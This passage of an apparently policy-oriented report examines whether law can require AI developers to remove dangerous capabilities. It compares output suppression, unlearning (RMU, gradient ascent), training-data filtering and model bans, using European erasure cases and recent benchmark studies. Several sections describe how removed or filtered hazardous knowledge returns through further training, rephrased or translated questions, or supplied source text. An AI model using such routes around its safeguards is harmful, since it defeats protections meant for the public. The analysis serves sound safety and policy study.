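They propose a standard of reasonable best efforts. A judge or regulator might expect a developer to remove specific training data and suppress related information in the outputs. If the developer did so and the model still produced something similar, the authority would not seek "massive fines" but would look at whether the developer had taken reasonable steps. In privacy cases, Bogen and colleagues suggest judging suppression by how hard it is for testers to extract the information. They see the closest legal parallel to suppression in a 2019 delisting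 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, which let Google hide search results without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

A reasonable-efforts rule tolerates some failures, which suits erasure better than it suits weapons. Bogen and colleagues leave it to judges and policymakers to decide how much each field requires. A regulator could require much more for weapons, but "reasonable" would then mean something very different from what it means in erasure law.

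Suppression also keeps hazardous material somewhere in the system, because a filter has to recognise what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues compare this to a Facebook scheme to stop intimate images being shared without consent, which asked people to upload the pictures they wanted blocked. Companies that build products on an open-weight model can add their own filters, but someone who downloads the model to misuse it will not.

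By mid-2025, developers already mostly used suppression filters and did not routinely use unlearning. Academics agreed on this at a meeting where they briefed data protection regulators from around the world, which *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises. Cooper and Liu were among them, so their agreement is not independent support for Bogen and colleagues. At least one expert disagreed about what should follow, arguing that people can get around filters and that what a model stores matters even if it rarely appears in an answer.

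Developers were also doing some removal. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier companies mentioned filtering their training data, but none explained exactly what it removed or how it measured the effect. An official applying a best-efforts standard would need that information.

### Withhold, recall or shut down the whole model

If nobody can cleanly separate a dangerous capability from the rest of a model, the government can act on the whole model. The MONITOR Act's licensing system and the shutdown powers in other American bills work this way. Officials would need to decide only whether the model was too dangerous to use, not where a capability sits in the weights or whether unlearning removed it thoroughly enough.

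One of the firmer statements of this view is an article in Tech Policy Press, which argues that for mandatory safety reviews to have any force, "they must be accompanied by a ban on dangerous AI models" that fail the reviews. It says the ban should include open-weight models, even though many people think such a ban is impossible to enforce. It compares this objection to one made against gun control, that only outlaws would keep banned guns. The orders under erasure law to destroy models trained on unlawfully obtained data are a closer parallel.

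The United States tried something like this in June 2026. According to The Next Web, a federal order restricted access to two Anthropic models by nationality, the first use of export controls against particular AI models instead of chips. Anthropic could not practically enforce the restriction on a shared cloud service, so it temporarily switched both models off for all users worldwide. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said the capability that prompted it was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

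Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* reports that more than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless, arguing that it took tools away from defenders while comparable ones remained available elsewhere. The Firefox team had used early access to one of the models, Mythos Preview, to fix 271 bugs in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had counted 1,596 flaws disclosed to 281 open-source projects.

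However, only 97 of those flaws had patches. The main shortage was of people to check and fix them, so a brief shutdown may have hurt those projects less than the number of disclosures suggests. The objection about comparable models is harder to answer. Withholding one company's model achieves little if a rival offers the same ability, and a removal mandate that applied to only one company would have the same weakness.

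A further difficulty is that the government would have to act before an open-weight model is released, because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes a milder version of this, with stricter conditions for more capable models and, in future, some weights available only to verified users.

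### Leave removal out of the law

The main public argument over restricting open-weight models began in July 2026 with the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported. The Trump administration considered acting against such models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories that it accused of distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

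On 24 July, technology companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 200 organisations eventually signed it, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Google and OpenAI signed a few days later, and Anthropic was then the most prominent company that had not signed. Many signatories had a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when there are more models to run, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out.

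The signatories argue that open weights let small companies, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without depending on one supplier, and let outside researchers examine the models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They say closed models also carry risks, because attackers can breach them and outsiders can miss their failures. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". But they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

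Anthropic replied on 27 July with a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He said that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies such as Anthropic from competition but do nothing about terrorists or hostile governments. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and acknowledged that the tests would work only if China took part.

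Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. In biology, he feared, a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus from easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. His argument is weaker for software, where the same tool can find a flaw and help fix it. This difference suggests that a single rule for all "dangerous capabilities" would be a mistake.

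Masnick (2026), writing on Techdirt in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accepted that safety testing matters but warned that a legal requirement can become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. He added that attempts to vet technologies in advance have tended to work badly. The Next Web noted that Anthropic had made a similar argument about its own models in June, when it said that a restriction takes a capability away only from people who obey it.

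Hardly anyone publicly took the opposite side. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* found nobody who would admit to leading the campaign for a ban. It also reported that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so few of the most advanced ones might soon fit Amodei's description of the models he supports, which are those without dangerous capabilities.

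Neither the letter nor Masnick mentions erasure law. The connection comes from earlier disputes over delisting, in which free-expression groups objected to letting a private company decide which lawful pages people could find. A company that risks a penalty for keeping a link, but none for removing it, has reason to remove too much. Applying this to AI is an inference, but the incentive would be much the same. A developer that faced fines for leaving hazardous biology in a model would lose little by removing related subjects as well. Excessive removal may also be harder to detect in a model than in search results, where a publisher may discover that a link is gone. A virologist who receives a vague answer may never know that a filter excluded the relevant papers.

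The evidence on over-removal is mixed. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much, discarding more than 8 per cent of their main training documents, and warned that standard tests might miss some of the effects. But scores on unrelated subjects barely changed, and EleutherAI concluded that filtering too little was the more common danger. A law could also penalise excessive removal, as China's standard penalises excessive refusals.

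Another worry is that governments would use such powers to control what models say about the world. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* raises it in connection with the Trump administration's interventions against Anthropic and OpenAI. A power to remove knowledge may be easier to abuse in this way than a power to block a release, because officials could choose which knowledge to remove and the public would still see a working model.

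### Where the four views part

Some opponents of a mandate support removal. EleutherAI signed the July letter, and its researchers are among the leading advocates of filtering. A person can think that developers should leave pathogen research out of the training data for open-weight models and still not trust a legislature to decide what must be left out.

The table compares the positions on seven questions. Several entries are inferences from arguments about filtering, bans or testing.

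| Question | Remove the knowledge | Suppress, with reasonable efforts | Act on the whole model | No removal mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does hiding count as removal? | No, because anyone with the weights can undo it | It can be enough, if extraction is hard | Only if officials judge the result safe | Companies should be free to rely on it |
| Can removal last? | Long enough to stop attackers who lack good data | Not reliably for broad subjects | It need not, if the model stays unavailable | Developers cannot guarantee it after release |
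| Who decides what must go? | Developers and scientists, perhaps from an official list | Developers first, then regulators and judges | Officials or approved testers | Developers and their customers |
| Who is exempt? | Unsettled | It depends on the area of law | Often smaller developers | Open models, until someone demonstrates harm |
| Who checks? | Testers who try to retrain the model | Testers who attack the product | Evaluators with access before release | Anyone who downloads the weights |
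| How far does an order reach? | Every copy of a model trained without the data | Products the company controls | Hosted models, but not downloaded copies | Not to foreign developers or their users |
| What happens on refusal? | Unsettled | Penalties for poor efforts, not for every failure | The developer cannot release or run the model | Action only after demonstrated harm |

If capabilities can be removed permanently, open release is compatible with strict limits on weapons knowledge, as AE Studio hopes. Otherwise, a government that considers a capability intolerable has little choice but to block publication of the weights. Whether hiding a capability would satisfy a removal requirement then matters mainly for models that stay on a company's servers.

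Exemptions determine how much of the market these requirements would cover. A framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It would exempt universities and most start-ups. But Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall, in which case an exempt developer could eventually build one.

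The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, supports a proposed duty to build a kill switch into AI systems, but notes that open-weight models cannot have one and are exempt. A large developer could also choose to pay the maximum fine, about $20 million a day, and keep its model running, whereas a court order to stop would be harder to ignore.

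## Whether hiding information counts as removing it

A search engine can comply with European erasure law by hiding a link, but a company with a customer database has to delete the record or make it anonymous. Language models don't fit neatly into either category, and European regulators have disagreed since 2023 about how erasure applies to them. A law that ordered developers to "remove" a dangerous capability without defining the word would probably lead to the same disagreement.

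### Search results

Hiding a link was enough in *Google Spain* because the judges were concerned with the profile that a search on someone's name assembles. It works less well against someone determined to find what Google has hidden. In *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016) studied 283 delisted news articles. The BBC, the *Telegraph*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Guardian* had republished the links without naming the people who had asked Google to delist them. The researchers still identified 80 of those people, who accounted for 103 of the articles (36 per cent), because each page had disappeared only from searches for one person's name. They also found two delisted articles from the Spanish newspaper *El Mundo* that had not appeared on any earlier list.

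The 36 per cent figure applies to British news articles already known to be delisted. Most requests to Google concern social media and profile sites, where Xue and colleagues expected identification to be much harder.

They also checked whether the republished links had drawn new attention to the people involved by comparing the two months before republication with the two months after. They had usable data on Google searches for 22 people and on Twitter posts for 44. In both groups, fewer than half received more attention after republication. Attention to a few people rose sharply, but this may have been chance.

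Google could make identification harder by hiding a delisted article from every search, but Xue and colleagues thought many people would regard that as a strong form of censorship. Current delisting protects people much better from a casual search than from a private investigator. That is a reasonable compromise for most erasure requests, but it would be a poor one for information about weapons, because the law would most need to stop determined searchers.

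### Whether the weights contain personal data

For a language model, whether blocking an answer is enough depends largely on whether the weights contain personal data. If they do, a company that merely stores the model is processing those data, and a person's right to erasure can extend to the weights. Otherwise, the right covers only what users type in and what the system answers, and blocking an answer may be the most the law can require.

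Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) took the second position in its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. It reasoned that training breaks text into words and fragments of words and keeps only numerical relationships between them. According to datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, the paper's first thesis was that storing a model does not count as processing personal data, because the model contains none. People could still ask a provider or operator to correct or delete a system's inputs and outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*. On this view, an output filter could be a complete remedy.

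Models sometimes repeat their training text. Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models by noting that they can reproduce personal information word for word. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) traces this to training sets copied from the web, which contain a lot of personal data. Larger models memorise more of it, though not perfectly.

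In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. As with other data, this depends on the means that people are reasonably likely to use, so a model that anyone can download may have to withstand much more than one that only a company's staff can access.

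Pesch (2025) cites the Board's opinion against Hamburg's position and reports, based on two independent sources, that the Hamburg authority explicitly gave up that position at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training.

A removal mandate could use the Board's approach, although the Board did not propose this. Officials would ask whether someone with realistic means could extract a capability, and the answer would depend on who has access to the weights. They would not have to establish where in the weights the capability sits.

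A German court has gone further and treated memorised text in a model as a copy, although it did so under copyright law. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. In *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the Munich Regional Court held that the model's parameters contained the lyrics, even though they were stored as numbers, because users could extract them in recognisable form. The court found that the memorised lyrics and the answers containing them each infringed copyright. Its judgment was still open to appeal.

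If that reasoning stands, a filter on ChatGPT's answers would deal with only half of the infringement. But courts do not all agree. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, an image-generator company, that a model is not itself an infringing copy if it does not store copies of its training pictures.

Song lyrics are also unusually easy to check, because a judge can compare the model's answer with the original line by line. There is no equivalent text for checking whether a model has the ability to help with a weapon. The Munich ruling makes it easier to argue that the law can apply to a model's weights, but it offers little guidance on how a court would recognise a capability in them.

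### False statements by ChatGPT

European regulators have had several chances to decide whether suppressing an answer satisfies the GDPR. The first followed a bug on 20 March 2023 that showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Besides the breach, the Garante was concerned that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages.

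The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set conditions for lifting the ban. One required OpenAI to provide a tool that would let people in Italy have false data about them corrected, whether or not they used ChatGPT. Where correction was technically impossible, they had to be able to obtain "the erasure of their personal data". The order did not specify whether OpenAI had to erase the data from the training set, the weights or the answers.

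By the end of April OpenAI had published a form for objections and deletion requests, and had told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct errors. It gave a fuller account in November 2023, which the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) summarises. OpenAI said it corrected errors where it could, for example by fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on chosen examples). Where correction was not enough, it kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers altogether, rather than erasing it as the Garante had asked. It had also trained its models to refuse requests for private information, except about public figures.

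On 29 April 2024, noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, announced a complaint in Austria in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it*. The complaint concerned a small error, a wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could block certain prompts but could not correct the date, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. The Austrian authority passed the case to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which had not yet dealt with it when Analytics Insight's *ChatGPT Under Fire* appeared.

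In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The violations included the unreported data breach and the lack of a documented legal basis for training. The Garante made no ruling on false statements. It agreed with a European task force that a company must still keep personal data accurate even if it warns users about unreliable answers. It also found that the legal question was far from resolved and that OpenAI's technical measures were still developing, so it classed the alleged violation as continuing.

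Because of that classification, the Garante handed this part of the case over to Ireland's data protection authority, which had become OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024. In cross-border cases, the GDPR gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment.

In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, this time in Norway, for a man named Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT had made up the crimes and the sentence, but it gave his home town and the number of his sons correctly. noyb (2025) asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it would give accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of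 his data and suggested a fine.

Holmen's case is a closer parallel to a dangerous capability than a wrong date of birth is. Apparently nobody had written the story ChatGPT told about him. The model had combined a few true details with an invented crime, so OpenAI could not have prevented the answer by deleting one false document. Deleting one document may not prevent a model from giving dangerous instructions either.

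ChatGPT has since stopped repeating the story. According to heise online, noyb attributes this to the chatbot's access to web search. That would be a change to the system around the model, so Holmen still can't be sure what the model would produce without web search. Analytics Insight reports that noyb also objects that OpenAI cannot simply hide wrong data while still using it internally.

The complainants argued that Norway should decide the case because OpenAI's Dublin office was mainly a sales operation with no real control over the model. But by the end of June 2025 Ireland had become the lead authority, according to noyb's log of the case. The group still listed the case as pending about 20 months after filing.

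The Italian fine was overturned too, when the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled it and the campaign in March 2026. The court ruled that the Garante should have handed over its whole case once Ireland took the lead. The Garante had argued that it remained responsible for violations completed before that date, but the court found no legal basis for the distinction. It did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that other European authorities with open investigations had already sent their files to Dublin.

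None of these proceedings has led to a public order requiring OpenAI to change a model's weights. Noyb came closest to seeking one when it asked for fine-tuning, which does alter the weights. But it did not ask OpenAI to retrain the model without Holmen's data, and a fine-tuned model may only have learned to give a different answer. The regulators did not formally accept suppression as a substitute for erasure, but people got suppression while the regulators worked out which of them was in charge.

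### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission has proposed making suppression an official fallback in some cases. Its Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package of amendments to EU digital laws, includes a clause on sensitive data in AI systems. Sensitive data covers the categories that the GDPR protects most strictly, such as health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Developers of AI models cannot easily avoid collecting it when they copy large parts of the web.

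Under the clause, a developer would first have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. If it still found some in its training data or model, it would have to remove them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it could leave the data in place, but it would have to protect them, effectively and without undue delay, from being used to produce outputs, disclosed, or otherwise made available to third parties.

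The clause cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the member states approve it. At the end of May 2026, PPC Land still described the GDPR changes as proposed. The Parliament and the member states did agree that month on amendments to the AI Act on sexualised images, but those came through a companion proposal.

The clause requires removal by default and allows shielding as an exception, but the exception could cover most finished models because retraining is expensive and the developer would be the first to judge whether the effort was disproportionate. A regulator could challenge that judgement only if it learned that the data were there.

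The ban on making the data available to third parties may matter more for open-weight models than the rule on outputs, because publishing the weights gives everyone a copy of whatever they contain. The wording therefore seems to allow a developer that relies on shielding to keep the model on its own servers, but not to release the weights. Nobody has tested this reading in court.

### How a removal mandate would probably develop

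These cases suggest that a removal mandate in AI law will tend to become a duty to suppress outputs, unless its text rules this out. A developer can add a filter quickly and cheaply, and can show an official that it works by typing in a forbidden question. Google, OpenAI and the Commission have each preferred some form of suppression where full removal would have been costly or removed too much.

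The comparison has limits, because erasure requests usually arrive after training, whereas a removal mandate would name its targets in advance. A developer could filter the data before training its next model, which would make it harder to argue that removal took disproportionate effort. The prediction is therefore strongest for models that already exist when a law takes effect. The Munich ruling also shows that a court may examine the model itself, not only its output, if a statute gives it a reason to.

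Strict wording may achieve little if officials check compliance only by asking the model questions. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) criticise many unlearning studies for counting a method as successful when the model stops giving the right answer, because a model that has merely learned to refuse can pass. Their examples include WMDP, a set of questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards on which a lower score counts as better unlearning. Rephrasing a question or asking it in another language often brings the answer back.

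Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that pass the test Marino and colleagues use, which compares the model with one retrained without the data. This test suits privacy and copyright claims, which concern particular data, but it is less suitable for dangerous capabilities because the retrained model may still have them.

A legislature that wanted more than suppression would therefore have to define the result as well as the method. It could require that the model lack the capability when testers run it without its filters and make a realistic effort to draw it out. It would also have to set a threshold. One expert at the meeting Gray and Smith summarise pointed out that tests can only estimate how reliably a system behaves, even though people talk about suppression and removal as if the answer were yes or no.

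Suppression could still be enough for some models that run only on the developer's servers. The developer can see when a user gets past a filter, repair the filter the same day and close the account. It can also let a vetted vaccine laboratory ask questions that it blocks for everyone else, which would be impossible if the knowledge were gone. But suppression is enough only if the filter covers every route to the model, including the versions used by business customers and the company's own staff, and the developer keeps the weights from being stolen. A few early successes in getting past the filter must also not be catastrophic. Detailed help with a pandemic pathogen would fail that last condition, while digitally undressing people in photographs may meet it from a regulator's point of view, although not from the victim's.

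A developer loses all of these advantages when it releases a model's weights, and a little further training can undo any refusals it built into them. A law could reasonably accept suppression for a hosted model and still require removal before the developer publishes its weights. If the developer could not show that the capability was gone, it would have to keep the model on its servers.

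## Whether a capability can be taken out of a model and stay out

Developers can keep some specialised knowledge out of a model by leaving it out of the training data, and tests suggest that the gap lasts through a good deal of further training. They have had much less success removing knowledge from finished models, which usually relearn it quickly. A method published in October 2026 does better, though on a fairly gentle test.

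### Retraining and its cheaper substitutes

A developer can always delete the unwanted data and train a new model from scratch, but this is expensive. Computer scientists have therefore looked for cheaper procedures that give the same result, which they call exact unlearning. Liu describes a simple one, SISA, which splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines the models' answers. Suppose Ana Ferreira's coffee wholesaler had trained ten such models on its customer files. If she asked for erasure, it would retrain only the model trained on her file, at about a tenth of the cost of retraining all ten.

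SISA suits large language models poorly. Much of their ability comes from training one large network on all the data, and ten smaller networks would probably do worse. Hazardous biology would also appear in all ten parts of the data, so the developer would have to retrain every network anyway.

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, keeps a single model and records its training in enough detail to repeat it exactly, including the order of the examples and the source of every random choice. To delete some examples, the developer goes back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on any of them, then repeats the rest of the training with those examples blanked out. Abdullah X tested this on a model with 2.8 billion weights by deleting a random 5 per cent of the examples. Every weight matched that of a separate reference run that had also skipped them.

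The replay saves little computation when the deleted examples are scattered. If k of them fall at random points in the training run, the earliest comes, on average, 1/(k + 1) of the way through. On average, a developer can therefore skip half the run when deleting one example, but only 1 per cent when deleting 99. The method also cannot be used on a model whose developer did not keep the records from the start.

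Most unlearning research on language models therefore concerns approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights of a finished model to get a result close to that of retraining. The most direct technique, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the next word of a text, and gradient ascent lowers it for the text to be forgotten. The procedure minimizes the average of log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability of the continuation y after the words x.

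That quantity has no lower limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model's general use of language. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, describe the usual repair, which adds a second term for text worth keeping:

loss = average log π(y|x) on text to forget + λ × ordinary training loss on text to keep

The number λ sets how much the second term counts. The two terms can pull the same weights in opposite directions, which seems most likely when the two kinds of text have a lot in common.

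Approximate methods fall short of retraining even when the data to remove is known exactly. Liu describes a 2023 contest in which entrants had to make a small image model match models retrained without certain photographs of faces. On the contest's measure, the retrained models scored about 0.19, the winning entry about 0.12 and plain gradient ascent about 0.06.

### Why the definition fits records better than capabilities

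The standard definition of unlearning compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the data. Marino and colleagues' formula with ε and δ is one version of this definition. Yoon and colleagues give a more general version, which allows any sensible measure of distance between the possible results of unlearning and of retraining. The distance must stay below a chosen tolerance. A tester could compare the models' weights or their behaviour, but either comparison requires an exact list of the data to remove, known as the forget set.

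Such a list can exist for a person's records, and the definition then gives a sensible result. If the wholesaler removes Ana's invoices, a model retrained without them is what she asked for. That model might still mention her bankruptcy because it also learned from the newspaper article. Yoon and colleagues accept this, since the definition covers only the influence of particular data, not what the model will say.

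A capability does not come with a list of records to delete. Yoon and colleagues point out that a developer told to make a model forget how to help with bombs must decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or a wider range of chemistry, and cannot work that out from the training data. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, add that a capability may come from records nobody has identified, so a forget set (the data chosen for the model to unlearn) that was picked for convenience can miss some of its sources.

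Even if the list is complete, a model retrained without the data may still have the capability. The definition can also be too strict. Suppose the list held 5,000 papers on dangerous pathogens, and those papers were the source of most of the original model's information about vaccines. An unlearned model that kept this information would fail the test, because a model retrained without the papers would have little of it.

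Yoon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a company that trains a model on worked mathematical solutions it had no right to use, which makes the model better at mathematics in general. If the company then blocks the answers to those problems, the improvement remains. To detect it, a tester would have to set new problems and compare the results with those of a model that never saw the solutions. Testers would need new problems for a weapons capability too, but they would not need to compare the model with a retrained one, because the public needs to know whether the model can help, wherever it learned to do so.

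### WMDP and RMU

Much of the evidence on removing hazardous knowledge comes from WMDP, the question set that Yoon and colleagues criticise as a measure of unlearning. Li and colleagues published the set in 2024 together with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method for lowering a model's score on it.

Experts wrote the biology questions, which cover subjects such as virology, the genetic engineering of viruses and the history of bioweapons. The questions ask for fairly harmless facts that tend to accompany dangerous ones. Each has four possible answers, so guessing earns 25 per cent. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer earns 46 per cent, so they made two stricter versions. One leaves out every question that three other models could answer from the four choices alone, and the other makes the model judge each answer separately. Even these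 versions test only knowledge of facts, so a model could do well on them without being able to guide anyone through a laboratory procedure.

RMU works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. On hazardous text, RMU trains the model to produce activations close to a random target, which leaves the later layers with little they can use. On ordinary text, it keeps the activations close to those of the original model. In simplified form, it minimises

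‖new activations on hazardous text − random target‖² + α × ‖new activations on ordinary text − original activations on ordinary text‖²

where α sets the balance between forgetting and preserving. Nothing in this objective rewards the model for losing the knowledge itself, and Ren and colleagues class RMU as a method of suppression.

Jin, Ma and colleagues applied RMU to Qwen3.5, a recent open-weight model with 35 billion weights (*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, 2026). The model's score on the biology questions fell from 83.2 per cent to 44.1 per cent, about what it could have scored by picking the longest answers. After ordinary further training on 250 million tokens (words or pieces of words), its score rose to 78.3 per cent. Other researchers had already recovered much of the knowledge that RMU and similar methods seemed to have removed.

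A law that measured removal only by the WMDP score on the day of release would have accepted the model at 44.1 per cent.

### Leaving the material out of the training data

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Their filter searched more than 400 million documents for about 6,000 terms they describe as relatively specific to biological threats. In the stronger version, they discarded every document that contained two or more of the terms. In the weaker version, a small AI classifier rechecked the suspect documents from the final phase of training, which cut the share discarded in that phase from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent.

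Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. The full run took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. They did better than chance on ordinary multiple-choice questions, and circuit breaking, a technique developers apply to a finished model to scramble its processing of harmful text, lowered the scores further. Ordinary training on encyclopaedia articles soon undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of training on some 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best existing safeguards could withstand.

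O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a lot. They reason that someone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, so an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good text to train on. Their models were also weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model had passed 50 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, far below Qwen3.5's 83.2 per cent.

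Filtering the training data failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, because they could still read a scientific text and use facts that had been left out of their training. Circuit breaking made up for this weakness, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

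This may matter less than it seems because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, a person with a search tool that finds the dangerous paper could read it themselves. That is true of an expert, but a beginner might still need the model to explain the paper and work out why an experiment had failed, and nothing in the study suggests that filtering prevents the model from giving that help. The same weakness could be useful on a hosted model, since the developer could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users only.

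O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats. This added no clear protection, and the filtered models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the invented documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### What developers have reported

Anthropic's experiment found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models, one on ordinary data and one on the same kind of data without documents that a classifier had marked as harmful because they concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Anthropic describes this as a 33 per cent reduction because it counts only accuracy above the 25 per cent expected from guessing: (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7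 − 25) ≈ 0.33. About two-thirds of the measurable knowledge therefore remained, although the unfiltered model had little to begin with. Chen and colleagues left the effect of further training to later research.

Their results with classifiers are a reason for caution about requiring filters by regulation. The classifier that was most accurate in preliminary tests was too expensive to run on all the data. When they used it only to double-check documents a cheaper classifier had marked, the final model scored slightly higher on hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered model. They suspect the made-up documents in the preliminary tests were too unlike real training data.

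OpenAI has given some of the more specific accounts of how developers of open-weight models filter training data. *gpt oss* reports that the company screened the training data of the open-weight models it released in August 2025 for hazardous biology, using filters built for GPT-4o. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half.

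OpenAI then tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could by training it on biological tasks with access to a web browser. The retrained model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of biological risk, according to *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. This is a more realistic test than a set of questions, but it does not show how much the filter contributed, because OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models and not with an unfiltered version of itself.

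*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that most frontier laboratories did some basic filtering of training data by early 2026, and its examples include Google's open-weight Gemma models. Filtering has not kept dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models in general. The released Qwen3.5 model still answered more than four-fifths of the WMDP biology questions correctly, whatever filtering its developer did.

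### Filtering single words

Deleting a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They either hid the unwanted tokens from the model or let it read them without learning to predict them. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing knowledge of weapons, in models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

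Filtering tokens removed less biology knowledge than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. They were also ten times as robust to deliberate retraining as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion weights, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. The document-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. This partly counters the worry that bigger models will infer what was filtered out. But predicting medical text takes many small facts, while a weapons capability might depend on reasoning out one missing step, and models of this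 size do not reason well enough to test that.

Another objection to filtering is that a model may need to know about a danger to recognise it and refuse. But Rathi and Radford found that token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than unfiltered ones.

### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Every filter misses some documents, and a model can learn from those it misses. Several groups have therefore tried to collect the hazardous knowledge in one part of the network and cut that part out. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model on English Wikipedia and reserved a small share of its weights for biology. Articles that a classifier had marked as biology changed only the reserved weights. They switched those weights off for articles clearly on other subjects, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.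 After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

Mislabelled articles do less harm under this method because, once the reserved share specialises in biology, it tends to absorb what the model learns from unmarked biology articles too. However, the method made the model about 6 per cent less efficient at learning general knowledge.

Shilov and colleagues then measured how much biology text each kind of model needed to catch up with one trained normally:

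| Method | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU on a finished model | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Removable part | 92 million tokens |

Deleting the removable part kept the capability out for about as long as strict filtering did, without removing the model's knowledge of three neighbouring subjects. The model was tiny, with 254 million weights.

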